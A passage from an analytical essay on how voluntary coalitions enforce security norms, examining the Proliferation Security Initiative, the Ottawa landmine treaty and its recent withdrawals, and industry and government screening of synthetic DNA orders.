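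The initiative did not create a new right to board ships on the high seas. A participant that wants to stop a foreign merchant ship there still needs the flag state's consent, unless an older exception applies or the Security Council has authorised the action. The ship can reach its destination before the flag state responds.

The United States therefore arranged consent in advance by signing boarding agreements with eleven flag states between 2004 and 2010. These agreements give it something like a standing power to board their ships, although the flag state typically has two hours to refuse a request.

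Ten of the eleven are flags of convenience, countries that register foreign-owned ships, usually with lighter taxes and rules. Focusing on them was sensible because more than 70% of commercial ships fly the flag of a country other than their owner's. The three largest registries by tonnage, Panama, Liberia and the Marshall Islands, all signed in 2004. A 2012 study by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, cited by the Congressional Research Service, found that ships under flags of convenience accounted for over 70% of reported sea transfers of destabilising military equipment, dual-use goods and narcotics over two decades. Four of the five flags of convenience that appeared most often in those transfers have signed agreements. The fifth, Honduras, has endorsed the initiative without signing one.

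This coverage has gaps. Owners can move a ship quickly from one registry to another. Permission to board does not always include permission to seize the cargo, so a boarding party could still have to let it go, as the Spanish sailors did. The initiative also covers only commercial transport, so a state can avoid it by using its own planes and ships. In the summer of 2002 a Pakistani military aircraft reportedly collected missile cargo in North Korea, and no participant could lawfully have intercepted it under these rules.

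### A. Q. Khan and the *BBC China*

Khan had begun by buying centrifuge parts for Pakistan's programme. Later he also sold nuclear technology to customers including Iran, North Korea and Libya, through a private network of engineers, brokers and workshops in several countries. The network could place orders wherever controls were weak. A factory in Malaysia, which was outside the Nuclear Suppliers Group, made centrifuge parts for Libya, and the network shipped them through Dubai.

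In October 2003 a consignment of these parts left Dubai for Libya via the Suez Canal on the *BBC China*, a German-owned ship. The owners, reportedly at the US government's request, sent the ship to Taranto in southern Italy, where the authorities searched it, so nobody had to board it by force on the high seas. On 19 December Libya announced that it would give up its nuclear and chemical weapons programmes. Khan confessed on Pakistani television the following February.

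Some Bush administration officials presented the seizure as a success for the initiative, but another, Assistant Secretary of State John Wolf, told *Arms Control Today* that it was a "separate" operation. Other accounts describe the seizure as part of an intelligence operation against Khan's network, which officials reportedly timed to push Libya towards disarmament.

Germany and Italy would probably have helped with the *BBC China* operation even without the initiative. Its principles were only weeks old, and both countries were close allies of the United States, which had been arranging interdictions with other governments before the initiative existed. A supporter could still credit the initiative, whatever the operation was called, because both countries were founders and the operation followed the initiative's pattern closely, with a cooperative owner and a search in port.

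The seizure itself is more likely to have influenced Libya. It deprived the Libyans of the parts and showed them how much Washington and London knew. But Libyan envoys had approached British intelligence in March 2003, seven months before the seizure and just before the invasion of Iraq, and their government had for years wanted economic sanctions lifted. With so many pressures on Libya, it is impossible to isolate the seizure's effect. It may have hurried a government that was already negotiating and made the centrifuge programme harder to hide in those talks. Any such effect would owe more to good intelligence than to the initiative.

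### Resolution 1540

In April 2004 the UN Security Council adopted Resolution 1540, which requires all states to enforce domestic controls over weapons of mass destruction and the materials for making them. The controls must cover borders, exports and trans-shipment (the passage of goods through one country on their way to another). The Council acted under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which allows its fifteen members to bind every other UN member, so national parliaments did not have to ratify the resolution.

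This came eleven months after the Kraków speech, but the drafting history casts doubt on the idea that a small group acted first and the rest of the world followed. Early American drafts called on states to interdict shipments where necessary. China objected, and the final text refers instead to "cooperative action to prevent illicit trafficking". It does not mention the initiative and provides no power of enforcement. The Council made export controls, which many countries already had, a legal requirement for almost every country, but left out interdiction, the practice that the coalition had introduced.

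The timing suggests that the initiative and the UN resolution had a common cause. Bush asked the UN for a resolution of this kind in September 2003, the same month as the Statement of Interdiction Principles and a month before the *BBC China* sailed. Both grew out of the same American policy, and Khan's exposure early in 2004 gave other governments another reason to agree. Some may have preferred a UN resolution to leaving the matter to the United States and its partners. But China's objection suggests that any link with the initiative made the resolution harder to pass.

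The initiative's participants rely on national law, so an interdiction fails in any port where the cargo is legal. Resolution 1540 helped by obliging states to close such gaps, including states that would never endorse an American-led coalition.

Later Security Council resolutions dealt more directly with the problem of the *So San*. Resolution 1874, which followed North Korea's second nuclear test in 2009, set out procedures for intercepting weapons on their way to or from the country. UN sanctions would now make a cargo of North Korean Scuds contraband, which the coalition had no power to do.

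A 2005 protocol to the main treaty against attacks on shipping is closer to the initiative's methods. It requires its parties to criminalize transporting these weapons and allows boarding with the flag state's consent, much like the American agreements. As a treaty, it binds only the states that ratify it.

### Who has endorsed it

The Proliferation Security Initiative's *Endorsing States List* (2024) names 116 states. Libya and Yemen, the destinations of the *BBC China* and the *So San*, are on it. The list does not include China, India, Pakistan, Indonesia, Brazil, South Africa, Egypt, Iran or North Korea.

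Russia is also missing from the initiative. It was slow to join because it doubted that stopping cargo in transit was consistent with accepted law, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russia Joins Proliferation Security Initiative*. It joined on 31 May 2004, the initiative's first anniversary. RFE/RL reported at the time that American officials expected China to follow, but China did not. Russia suspended its participation in 2022, according to *Five more African countries join Proliferation Security Initiative* by TASS, the Russian state news agency.

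Indonesia's absence matters because its waters lie across the main sea routes between the Indian and Pacific Oceans. In March 2006 it turned down a personal request from Condoleezza Rice, the US secretary of state, saying that the initiative conflicted with the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea. Three months later its defence minister said that the government might take part case by case, without endorsing the principles. India and Pakistan have sent observers to exercises, also without endorsing the principles.

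North Korea, one of the initiative's main targets, warned that it would treat South Korea's joining as an act of war. South Korea hesitated for years and avoided a 2007 exercise, reportedly for fear of antagonising the North. It endorsed the initiative's principles on 26 May 2009, the day after North Korea tested a nuclear device.

The total of 116 is a poor guide to how much these states would actually do, because endorsing the principles creates no legal duty and places almost no burden on them. Barrett's warning about treaties that everyone joins because they require little also applies here. The initiative's practical strength comes more from the few navies and intelligence services that can find a suspect ship, and from the flag states and ports that can permit a search.

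### Legality, secrecy and targets

The Russian and Indonesian objection about legality has a fairly good answer. Participants promise to stay within national and international law, and the boarding agreements rest on consent. If they keep that promise, the initiative takes no rights away from states outside it. But this also means the initiative gives its members little power they did not already have. The Congressional Research Service considers it unclear whether the *So San* episode would have ended differently if the initiative had existed. The United States is also in an awkward position because it has never ratified the Law of the Sea Convention. Senior American officers told Congress that this made it harder to recruit new participants.

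Secrecy is a more serious problem, since it prevents outsiders from judging whether the initiative works. Rice credited it with eleven interdictions in nine months in 2005. In 2006 Robert Joseph, an under secretary of state, counted roughly two dozen times that partners had worked together in the year to April, and soon afterwards said that the initiative had helped to stop more than 30 shipments. He mentioned missile exports to Iran and equipment related to heavy water for its nuclear programme. In May 2008 the State Department described five cases, according to the Arms Control Association's *States Meet to Enhance WMD Initiative*.

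These figures are hard to interpret. Thirty interceptions would be impressive out of 40 attempted shipments but much less so out of 400, and nobody outside the intelligence services can even roughly estimate the total. A rising count might also reflect more smuggling or better intelligence. The United States was already stopping shipments before 2003, so some of the thirty would have been caught anyway. Governments have a real reason to withhold details, because publishing a case may reveal to a smuggler how they found him, but they could still show the full record to a legislature in private.

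Congress has tried to get such a record. A 2007 law required annual reports and ordered the administration to act on recommendations from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditors, who wanted clear responsibilities and ways to measure results. The administration reported late on those recommendations. GAO's *Nonproliferation* (2008) found that the administration had still not issued the required directive to its agencies, and in 2012 GAO again asked for better measures of effectiveness. This oversight covers only the American part of the work. The initiative has no body that hears complaints, so the owner of a wrongly delayed cargo would have to go to the courts or government of the state that stopped it.

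Another difficulty is that the principles target states and non-state actors "of proliferation concern", and the participants decide who those are. Israel is a participant, although it has nuclear weapons and is outside the NPT. Yemen kept its Scuds after giving Washington a promise. Supporters can fairly reply that the two most frequent targets, North Korea and Iran, are under Security Council sanctions, so the coalition does not choose them alone. That defence holds only while the sanctions are in force, and Iran has not been under them continuously.

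### Exercises and Iran, 2025–2026

The participants still hold joint exercises. In April 2025 France hosted fourteen states at the Toulon naval base, where French sailors, soldiers and customs officers practiced intercepting a suspect ship (Proliferation Security Initiative, *2025 PSI Golden Isles exercise held in France*, 2025). In December experts from 26 countries met in Tokyo for Exercise Pacific Shield, which included live drills by Japanese, Australian, South Korean and American forces. New Zealand offered to host the next exercise in 2026.

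The Tokyo statement, published by the Australian Department of Defence (2025), also recalled an earlier call for the initiative to address cryptocurrency payments and "intangible technology transfers", such as designs sent electronically. Boarding ships cannot stop either of these. If smugglers email the designs and have the parts made near the buyer, there may be no suspicious shipment to intercept.

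Iran has been the main focus since then. When UN limits on its missile programme were about to expire in October 2023, a group of endorsing states said they would keep acting against its missile trade under their own principles, in a statement published by the German Federal Foreign Office. For nearly two years, the coalition's commitments took the place of the lapsed UN limits. In August 2025 Britain, France and Germany began the procedure to restore UN sanctions, arguing that Iran was not meeting its obligations under the 2015 nuclear deal. The Security Council did not vote to keep the sanctions lifted, and they returned at the end of September, as Daily Baltic's *Lithuania joins statement backing UN sanctions on Iran* (2026) recounts. Russia and China, two of the most important states outside the initiative, rejected the restoration as invalid.

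On 2 October 2026, the initiative's anniversary, the United States and other participants promised to share intelligence more closely, speed up procedures for passing on information, and interdict weapons-related cargo, including drones, going to and from Iran. By then the United States had been at war with Iran for about six months, and its navy had carried out blockade operations around the Strait of Hormuz. A country enforcing a lawful wartime blockade may stop neutral ships without asking their flag states, but the initiative never gave participants that power. The joint statement also supported Operation Economic Outcast, an American sanctions campaign, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US, partners tighten efforts to block weapons transfers to Iran*. Lithuania said it signed to support international work on nuclear non-proliferation, but by signing it also endorsed the American campaign.

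## The landmine ban: a treaty made without the great powers

An antipersonnel mine explodes when a person steps on or touches it. Armies lay these mines to slow an enemy's advance, and many stay in the ground for decades after the fighting and kill and maim farmers and children. In December 1997, 122 governments signed a treaty in Ottawa that bans them completely, but the United States, Russia and China did not sign.

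The Proliferation Security Initiative relies on powerful navies and has created almost no new law. The Ottawa treaty, by contrast, was made without the great powers and places a strict legal duty on its members. It gives them no means of stopping an outsider's mines and sets no penalty for staying out. Members influence outsiders mainly through stigma, the shame of using a weapon that most of the world has condemned.

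### Fourteen months from challenge to signature

In the mid-1990s governments negotiated over mines under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose consensus rule later held up the talks on autonomous weapons. Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026) recounts that the states that used mines most would not agree to a ban. In May 1996 the delegates settled for revised rules that let armies keep using antipersonnel mines. The mines had to contain enough metal for a detector to find, and those scattered from aircraft or artillery had to destroy themselves after a set time.

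That October Lloyd Axworthy, Canada's foreign minister, hosted 50 states and 24 observers in Ottawa to discuss strategy. At the end he invited governments to return in fourteen months to sign a treaty banning landmines, although nobody had yet negotiated one. Canada worked with other small and medium-sized countries that already agreed with one another, and with the International Campaign to Ban Landmines (ICBL), a network of non-governmental organisations. They deliberately bypassed the UN's disarmament bodies.

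The organisers saved time by selecting participants who shared their goal of a total ban. In June 1997, governments meeting in Brussels issued a declaration supporting one, and only states that endorsed it could take full part in the final negotiations in Oslo that September. This kept out most of the governments that would have tried to weaken the text.

The Oslo conference could also decide by a two-thirds vote if it failed to reach consensus. Delegates never needed to vote, but the rule changed everyone's bargaining position. The United States took part and asked for exceptions, including one for mines in Korea. Under a consensus rule it could have held up the treaty until it got them, but in Oslo it would have needed the support of more than a third of the delegations to block the treaty. The other delegations refused the exceptions, and the United States declined to sign.

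The treaty also forbids reservations, which are statements that exempt a state from part of a treaty it joins. This made the rule simple, but a country that wanted even one exception, such as keeping mines along a dangerous border, had to stay out altogether.

The delegates adopted the text on 18 September 1997, and it came into force on 1 March 1999, faster than any earlier multilateral arms treaty. Members may never use, make, acquire, stockpile or transfer antipersonnel mines. They must destroy their stocks within four years and clear their mined land within ten.

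The fourteen-month figure makes the process look somewhat faster than it was. The United States had suspended exports of these mines in October 1992, so at least one government had recognised the danger five years before the signing.

### The states that stayed out

The treaty had 166 members on 1 November 2025, and 31 states remained outside it, according to ICBL-CMC's *Landmine Monitor 2025* (2025), the annual survey by the ICBL and its sister campaign against cluster munitions. The states outside included the United States, Russia, China, India, Pakistan, Israel, Iran, Egypt, Vietnam and both Koreas.

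Several states outside the Ottawa treaty explain their position each year when the UN General Assembly votes on a resolution supporting it. In 2024 Cuba, Egypt, India, Iran, Pakistan and South Korea said that they shared the treaty's humanitarian aims but had security needs that kept them from joining. Egypt and Iran also objected that it was negotiated outside the UN. That objection would be stronger if the treaty bound them, but it creates duties only for states that choose to join. Security Council Resolution 1540, by contrast, imposed duties on states that had no vote on it.

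The resolution has gained support. In 1997, 142 states voted for it and 18 abstained. In 2024, 173 voted for it and 14 abstained, and Russia cast the only vote against. But a vote commits a government to very little, so what states outside the treaty have done with their mines is better evidence.

### How outsiders behaved

The treaty deserves less credit for restraint in exports than one might expect. The American export moratorium began five years before the treaty was signed, so the treaty can't have caused it, although later pressure may have helped keep it in place. In June 2022 the Biden administration promised not to transfer antipersonnel mines and, except on the Korean Peninsula, not to help anyone do what the treaty prohibits, but in November and December 2024 it announced two transfers of mines to Ukraine. Iran has also recently advertised mines for export.

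The record on production is better. More than fifty countries have made antipersonnel mines at some time. ICBL-CMC now lists twelve countries outside the treaty as producers, but only four of them, India, Myanmar, Russia and South Korea, appear to be actively making or developing mines. The other eight are listed because they have not promised to stop permanently.

ICBL-CMC found new mine use between mid-2024 and October 2025 by the governments of only four of the 31 states outside the treaty: Russia, Myanmar, Iran and North Korea. Some of the other 27 were at peace and had no reason to lay mines, so their restraint may be weak evidence that stigma deters states outside the treaty. Myanmar's army has used mines every year since the first edition of ICBL-CMC's survey in 1999, and stigma has evidently had no effect on it.

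Members have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines, and 94 countries have finished destroying their stocks. These figures measure members' compliance and not the behavior of outsiders, but destroying a mine does prevent anyone from laying, stealing or selling it. Greece missed its 2008 deadline and Ukraine missed its 2010 deadline, and both still hold stocks.

Although it has not joined the treaty, the United States was among the three largest donors to mine clearance and related work in 2024, along with Germany and the European Union. American funding cuts have since forced some programmes to close, according to The Star's *Landmine casualties hit a four-year high* (2025).

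The 2026 edition of Landmine Monitor, published in November, counts at least 6,929 people killed or injured in 2025. MAG's *2026 Landmine Monitor out now* (2026) puts this at 10% more than the year before and the most since 2020. At least 1,955 of the casualties died, according to Teknisk Ukeblad's *Mørkt år for minerydding* (2026). About 84% were civilians. ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026) gives 1,891 casualties for Myanmar and 1,602 for Syria, so two countries that never joined the treaty accounted for just over half the total.

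These totals are a poor test of the treaty, because they also include casualties from unexploded bombs and from improvised mines made by armed groups. Many of Syria's victims were people returning home after the Assad government fell. But casualties from factory-made antipersonnel mines also rose, reaching 1,540 in 2024, three times as many as in 2020 and the most since 2011.

### Stigma or obsolescence

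In *Norms Without the Great Powers* (2017), the political scientist Adam Bower argues that a treaty can change the standards by which governments judge one another even if the strongest states reject it. Scholars of international relations have often assumed that a norm needs powerful states to establish and enforce it. The landmine ban is one of Bower's two main cases. He argues that once a large group of states has written a clear rule, they and allied campaigners judge every state by it. A state outside the treaty that lays mines then has to explain itself to governments whose cooperation it wants. It may use fewer mines, deny using them or call the case exceptional, and each of these responses treats the rule as the normal standard.

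The American policy of 2022 fits this account well. The United States had refused to sign the treaty, but it adopted most of the treaty's prohibitions, with an exception for Korea, where it had also wanted one in 1997. Singapore, which has not joined the treaty either, votes for the annual resolution while maintaining that a blanket ban may be counterproductive.

The rival explanation is that armies gave up mines because they no longer needed them. Some military statements support this. In January 2024 the commander of Latvia's armed forces, Leonīds Kalniņš, said that far more efficient weapons could do the same job. He added that mines do little against mechanised infantry and that guarding minefields around the clock takes many people. Finland's defence forces said in 2022 that they did not regard antipersonnel mines as a critical capability. If most armies thought like this, the treaty's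 members were already willing to give up mines, and its large membership is weak evidence of a strong norm.

The two explanations differ most clearly where an army believes mines would help it. Russia has used them extensively in Ukraine, and the United States supplied them once Ukraine was struggling to hold its lines. Both facts favour the argument from military value. But that argument does not easily explain the 2022 policy, since a government has no need to forbid a weapon its army doesn't want. It also does not explain why 94 countries destroyed mines they could have left in storage.

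The stigma against landmines probably strengthened restraint where mines were only moderately useful, but it has been much weaker where a government thought it might lose a war without them.

### Five members leave

On 18 March 2025 the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland jointly recommended leaving the treaty. They said security in their region had fundamentally deteriorated and the military threat to NATO members bordering Russia and Belarus had grown. They wanted their forces to have "flexibility and freedom of choice". Finland's prime minister announced similar plans on 1 April. He said Finland faced no immediate military threat but wanted more versatile ways to prepare for changes.

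The three Baltic states notified the UN on 27 June 2025 that they were withdrawing from the treaty, and left exactly six months later. Finland gave notice on 10 July and left on 10 January 2026. Poland gave notice on 20 August and left on 20 February 2026.

These were the first withdrawals from the treaty. Until then, all five states had voted for the annual UN resolution and condemned Russia's use of mines. Lebanon joined in the meantime, and the treaty now has 162 members.

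The military case for leaving is less clear than the ministers suggested. Three months before their statement, Estonia's commander, Andrus Merilo, told a parliamentary committee that the country could defend itself without withdrawing. Latvia's forces had reached the same view in January 2024. Finland completed a review in March 2025 but did not publish it. A defender of the ministers could reply that the commanders were judging present needs, while a government must plan for a long war, which may be quite different. Military analysts cited by The Star thought mines could help Ukraine slow Russian advances.

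The treaty's exit rule also gave these governments a reason to hurry. A withdrawal takes effect after six months, but a state that is in an armed conflict at that point remains bound until the conflict ends. The rule is meant to stop members from abandoning the ban just when they are tempted to use mines. As a result, a government that thinks it may want mines in a war has to withdraw at least six months before the war starts.

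Poland and Finland now plan to manufacture millions of antipersonnel mines, according to Euronews' *Nach Jahrzehnten des Verbots* (2026). Lithuania has also said it will produce them.

### Lithuania and cluster munitions

Lithuania had already left a related treaty, the Convention on Cluster Munitions, which banned those weapons in 2008. Cluster munitions are bombs, rockets or shells that scatter many smaller bombs, some of which fail to explode and lie on the ground much as mines do. MAG (2026), a mine-clearance charity, describes the Ottawa treaty as the inspiration for the convention. Another group of willing states negotiated the convention outside the UN, again without the United States, Russia or China.

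Lithuania gave notice on 6 September 2024 and left on 6 March 2025, twelve days before the joint statement on landmines. No state had left that convention before. The Lithuanian government cited Russia's use of cluster munitions in Ukraine and worsening regional security. The convention had bound Lithuania but not Russia, the neighbour it feared, or its nearest allies, since Estonia, Latvia, Finland and Poland had never joined.

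### Ukraine tries to suspend the ban

Ukraine joined the landmine treaty in peacetime but wanted to be free of it once at war. Under the treaty's exit rule, a withdrawal would not take effect until the war ended. On 18 July 2025 Ukraine notified the UN that it was suspending the treaty's operation instead, an option that is not in the treaty's text.

The Ukrainian government relied on Article 62 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which in narrow conditions lets a state suspend a treaty after a fundamental change of circumstances. It argued that it had accepted the ban believing that the Budapest Memorandum protected Ukraine. In that 1994 document, Russia, Britain and the United States promised not to use force against Ukraine. Russia's invasion, the government argued, had removed the basis on which Ukraine gave up its mines.

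ICBL-CMC answers that the landmine treaty applies "under any circumstances" and has no exception for victims of aggression. A government that joined knew the ban would apply in war, so it can hardly call war an unforeseen change. ICBL-CMC also contends that Article 73 of the Vienna Convention rules out the Ukrainian argument during hostilities. This is less convincing than the landmine treaty's own wording, because the article only leaves open questions arising from an outbreak of hostilities. Canada and the UN also hold that the landmine treaty does not permit suspension.

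The legal answer does not address Ukraine's practical complaint. Ukraine's foreign ministry says that Russia's mass use of mines since 2022 has created "an asymmetric advantage for the aggressor". Mines and unexploded ordnance may contaminate almost a quarter of Ukraine. Landmine Monitor 2026 found that Ukraine had also been using antipersonnel mines.

A successful suspension could do the treaty more harm than the five withdrawals. Estonia and the others followed the exit procedure and remained bound for six months. If members could also suspend the ban whenever somebody attacked them, it would stop applying to many of the states most likely to lay mines.

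### How the remaining members answered

At least 22 members expressed concern about the withdrawals. Austria regretted them and hoped the five states would still promise never to use or produce mines. The African Group of states warned that leaving would undo hard-won gains and damage confidence in the treaty. Ichikawa Tomiko, the Japanese diplomat who presided over the members' meetings, said she was fully aware of the five countries' security concerns but called their decision a marked setback. Mirjana Spoljaric, president of the International Committee of the Red Cross, rejected the idea that armies could lay "safe" mines. Global Issues' *UN urges adherence to mine ban treaty* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the UN's human rights chief, Volker Türk, again asked states to recommit to ending the production and use of mines.

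ICBL-CMC nevertheless found the public reaction "relatively muted". The treaty sets no penalty for leaving, and several of its remaining members had little wish to punish the states that left, which are NATO allies they have promised to defend.

Treaty members can at least question one another. In July 2025 Thailand accused Cambodia of laying new mines along their disputed border and used the treaty's procedure to demand clarification through the UN secretary-general. Cambodia denied it. Whether or not the accusation was true, Thailand had a text to cite and a recognised place to complain. Nobody can use that procedure against Russia or Myanmar, because neither has joined the treaty.

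### When the dangerous neighbour never joined

Like carbon emissions, landmines do harm in small increments, so a partial ban still does some good. Each mine not laid may spare a life or a limb, whatever Russia does elsewhere. Antipersonnel mines contaminated land in 99 states in 1999 and in 57 by 2024. Even without the great powers' signatures on the treaty, 32 members have now cleared every minefield they knew of.

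The ban, however, is a much greater sacrifice for some members than for others. A country with no hostile neighbour gives up a weapon it would probably never use, but Estonia gave up one that its government now thinks it may need against Russia, which is not bound by the ban. In Barrett's terms, the treaty was self-enforcing along Russia's border while war looked unlikely, but it included nothing to compensate members there if that changed.

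The Montreal Protocol provides payments to poorer members. A landmine equivalent might be to offer states help defending their borders by other means in return for staying in the treaty. The replies that ICBL-CMC quotes express regret and ask the five states to reconsider, but none offers such help.

A treaty member that borders a dangerous outsider can still decide to keep the ban. Norway also borders Russia, but it stayed in the treaty and joined the governments that criticised the withdrawals. Its border is short and it judged its own risks differently, so its choice doesn't prove that Finland or Estonia was wrong to leave.

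## Screening DNA orders: firms police a market that rivals can undercut

Many companies that make DNA check orders for material that could help somebody build a dangerous virus or toxin. They pay for this screening, while competitors sell the same product without it. Estonia faced a similar difficulty when it gave up its landmines while neighboring Russia kept its own.

DNA is a long molecule built from four chemical units called bases, and their order, or sequence, carries the instructions for making a living thing. A gene synthesis company makes DNA to order. A customer, usually a laboratory, sends in a sequence as text, and the company builds the molecule and ships it. Researchers use synthetic DNA to develop vaccines, medicines and crops, and they don't need a sample of the organism whose sequence they are copying.

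This convenience also means that locking up samples of a virus no longer keeps it out of reach. In 2002, scientists at Stony Brook in New York made infectious poliovirus from synthetic DNA, without starting from live virus (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026, *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*). Such work still takes skill, and experts disagree about how much protection the need for skill provides.

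Suppliers that screen DNA orders have to worry about a supplier that doesn't, because it would fill an order from the rare malicious customer who would do the harm.

### How the companies organised

In June 2006 a reporter for *The Guardian* ordered a short, harmless piece of smallpox DNA and received it at a London address. Some manufacturers already feared that they might unwittingly help a customer commit a crime, because in 2004 Congress had outlawed creating the smallpox virus without permission, with a minimum sentence of 25 years. Blue Heron, an American firm, had been among the first to check orders.

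Blue Heron and six other companies formed a consortium that summer to prevent misuse and to lobby, before anything went wrong, for rules they considered sensible. The group relied on volunteers and eventually became inactive. Five German firms started another consortium in 2007 and drafted a code under which a human expert would examine every suspicious match.

In 2009 two of the largest manufacturers, GeneArt and DNA2.0, proposed a cheaper method in which software would compare each order with a prepared list and no expert would look at the result. Critics said this was weaker than what many firms already did, and the journal *Nature* called the dispute a "standards war". The proposal's backers had withdrawn it by September. On 19 November the same two companies joined Blue Heron, GenScript and Integrated DNA Technologies to found the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC), whose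 protocol kept human review.

So the cheaper standard lost, at least among large companies with reputations to protect. Such criticism probably has less effect on a small, little-known supplier.

### What members promise

An IGSC member first takes the customer's name, institution and contact details and checks them against government lists of people and organisations it must not supply. Software then compares the ordered sequence with a database of regulated pathogens and with public collections of genetic sequences. If a match is worrying, an expert decides whether to accept the order, ask the customer more questions or refuse. Members keep screening records for eight years and have a procedure for reporting suspicious orders to the authorities. Since 2017 they have also promised to supply DNA from regulated pathogens only to laboratories doing demonstrably legitimate research.

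Enforcement is weak. Before joining, a company must show that it can screen orders, but the consortium does not require a retest afterwards, according to EBRC's *Security Screening in Synthetic DNA Synthesis* (2022). A workshop report, *Testing Sequence Screening*, describes the two sets of sequences that the consortium used to test new members as significantly out of date.

The consortium's market share is also less certain than the usual figure suggests. *Gene synthesis companies establish measures to counter bioterrorism* (European Biotechnology Science and Industry News, 2009) reported that the five founders held 80% of the synthetic DNA market when the consortium began. The trade publication GEN made the narrower claim that they accounted for 80% of all synthesized genes. GEN's claim is more plausible, because most suppliers at the time sold short strands and gene-length DNA was a small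 part of the business.

By 2022 the consortium's membership had more than quadrupled to 23, yet *Preventing the Misuse of DNA Synthesis*, from the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, still put the consortium's share of the industry at roughly 80%. The unchanged figure may be an old estimate that people keep repeating. AEI's *Competitive Compliance* (2026) makes only the safer claim that members have most of the world's gene synthesis capacity.

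Screening looks much less common when measured by number of companies instead of share of sales. Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues (2026) report in *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* that only 69 of more than 700 known suppliers worldwide have screening that an outsider can identify from public information. Others may screen without advertising it. Both figures could be right, since a few large firms make most of the DNA. But a malicious customer needs only one willing seller, so the number of sellers who don't check matters more than their share of sales.

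### The price of checking

The first comparison is cheap because SecureDNA, a project that began at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), and IBBIS, a biosecurity organisation in Geneva, both give screening software away. Paying an expert to examine a match and contact the customer is the expensive part, and that cost does not fall when DNA gets cheaper. If follow-up adds an average of $5 to each order, that is 1% of a $500 sale but 10% of a $50 one. Suppliers and others told the US government in 2020 that screening had become a markedly larger share of the cost of making short DNA strands.

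A supplier that skips screening can charge less and deliver sooner. Zakaria and colleagues call this a free-rider problem, because the supplier still benefits when other companies' checks prevent misuse. The supplier may also attract customers whose orders other companies would question. Competitors can undercut AI companies' voluntary promises in the same way.

This helps explain why some companies are asking for regulation. In June 2026 leaders of American DNA manufacturers signed an open letter urging Congress to make screening and record-keeping compulsory. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) also lists the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI as signatories.

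Established companies have a selfish reason to want a law requiring screening, because they can absorb the cost more easily than small rivals can. Mehta and Hopkins (2026) favour compulsory screening but acknowledge this danger in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*. They think public standards and a competitive market in screening services would reduce it, since a small supplier could then buy the checks instead of building its own system. That seems right for the software, but someone would still have to pay for the follow-up.

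### Tests of the suppliers

In the best-known test, made public in May 2024, Edison, Toner and Esvelt ordered from 38 suppliers, and 36 shipped material that the researchers thought effective screening would have stopped. IGSC membership made almost no difference in this test. Zakaria and colleagues report that 12 of the 13 members tested shipped the material, which means that 24 of the 25 non-members did too.

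The consortium called the study misleading, saying that the suppliers knew the orders came from people connected with prominent MIT laboratories and that its members had carried out their checks correctly. Zakaria and colleagues describe a customer whom suppliers had much less reason to trust. Two of these researchers work for IBBIS and SecureDNA, and Esvelt helped to found SecureDNA, so several of the critics have a stake in better screening. But if the consortium's members followed the protocol and still shipped the material, the gap may lie in the protocol.

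Kane and Parker also found uneven practice when they interviewed 18 companies in 2024. The companies treated every purchase as potentially dangerous until checks had cleared it, but they differed in how sensitive their screening was and how they monitored it. The researchers attributed these differences to a lack of standard oversight. Companies that agree to an interview about security are probably more careful than average.

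In October 2025 a team that included Microsoft and two DNA manufacturers reported that some screening tools had missed dangerous sequences. The team then helped write a software patch, and in a second trial the tools caught all but 3%. This is an encouraging sign that companies can repair screening software quickly once somebody has tested it, but the patch has no effect on suppliers that don't use such software.

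### Twenty years from advice to a rule

A US advisory board proposed in December 2006 that the government make research funding conditional on buying from suppliers that screen orders. Officials instead chose voluntary guidance, which was easy to revise and needed no enforcement agency. The Department of Health and Human Services issued it in October 2010. Some commenters on the draft wanted customers to be able to appeal when a company refused an order. The department declined because companies already reserved the right to refuse. Researchers whom a supplier wrongly turned away therefore gained no formal remedy.

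A revision in October 2023 extended the advice to shorter strands, to RNA (a related molecule) and to benchtop synthesizers, which make DNA in the buyer's own laboratory. Following it remained voluntary. California had gone slightly further in 2022 with a law requiring its state university system to buy from suppliers with safeguards.

President Biden's order on AI, also in October 2023, took up the advisory board's idea. The *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024), from the White House science office (OSTP), required researchers with federal life-science grants to buy only from suppliers that screened orders. Suppliers only had to declare that they complied. The requirement was due to start on 26 April 2025, but President Trump had revoked Biden's order that January. On 5 May 2025 he ordered officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days and to produce a strategy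 for buyers without federal money by November.

Both deadlines passed, and Epstein and colleagues found American researchers unsure which rules still applied. A replacement policy came on 5 November 2026, fifteen months late. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* sets out its terms. Anyone who receives federal life-science money, directly or through another grantee, must buy synthetic DNA and RNA, as well as benchtop machines, from approved suppliers. Those suppliers must verify customers, report flagged orders, keep records for at least eight years and use a screening system that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has tested. New benchtop machines must not run jobs that such a system has not cleared.

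A violation can cost a researcher's institution its funding immediately and bar it from federal money for up to five years. That is a much stronger incentive than the 2024 framework offered. The policy also replaces suppliers' own assurances with testing. It takes full effect only in October 2027, almost 21 years after the advisory board's proposal.

Other governments are at different stages:

| Place | Measure | Position in late 2026 |
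|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Screening guidance for suppliers and users, October 2024 | Published, but voluntary |
| European Union | Biotech Act, proposed December 2025 | Not yet law. Mehta and Hopkins expect adoption in 2027 |
| New Zealand | Gene Technology Bill | Stalled over its provisions on genetically modified organisms |
| United States | Two bills in Congress, S. 3741 and H.R. 10197 | Not passed |

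The European proposal would go furthest of these. It would require every business that makes or sells synthetic DNA in the EU to screen every customer's orders. National authorities would audit the businesses, and fines could reach 5% of worldwide annual revenue.

### Reaching a supplier through its customers

The American policy is a form of conditional access. A supplier that refuses to screen loses customers who spend federal money, but the government does not order it to screen. Suppose a company earns 20 cents of profit on each dollar of sales, and screening every order would cost it 3 cents per dollar. Complying is profitable if more than 15% of its sales go to federally funded laboratories, whether or not the company cares about biosecurity or joins the consortium.

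This pressure is probably decisive for a company that sells mainly to American universities. A 2015 study by the J. Craig Venter Institute, a genetics research centre, found that federal grantees and contractors made up a very large share of American customers for gene-length DNA.

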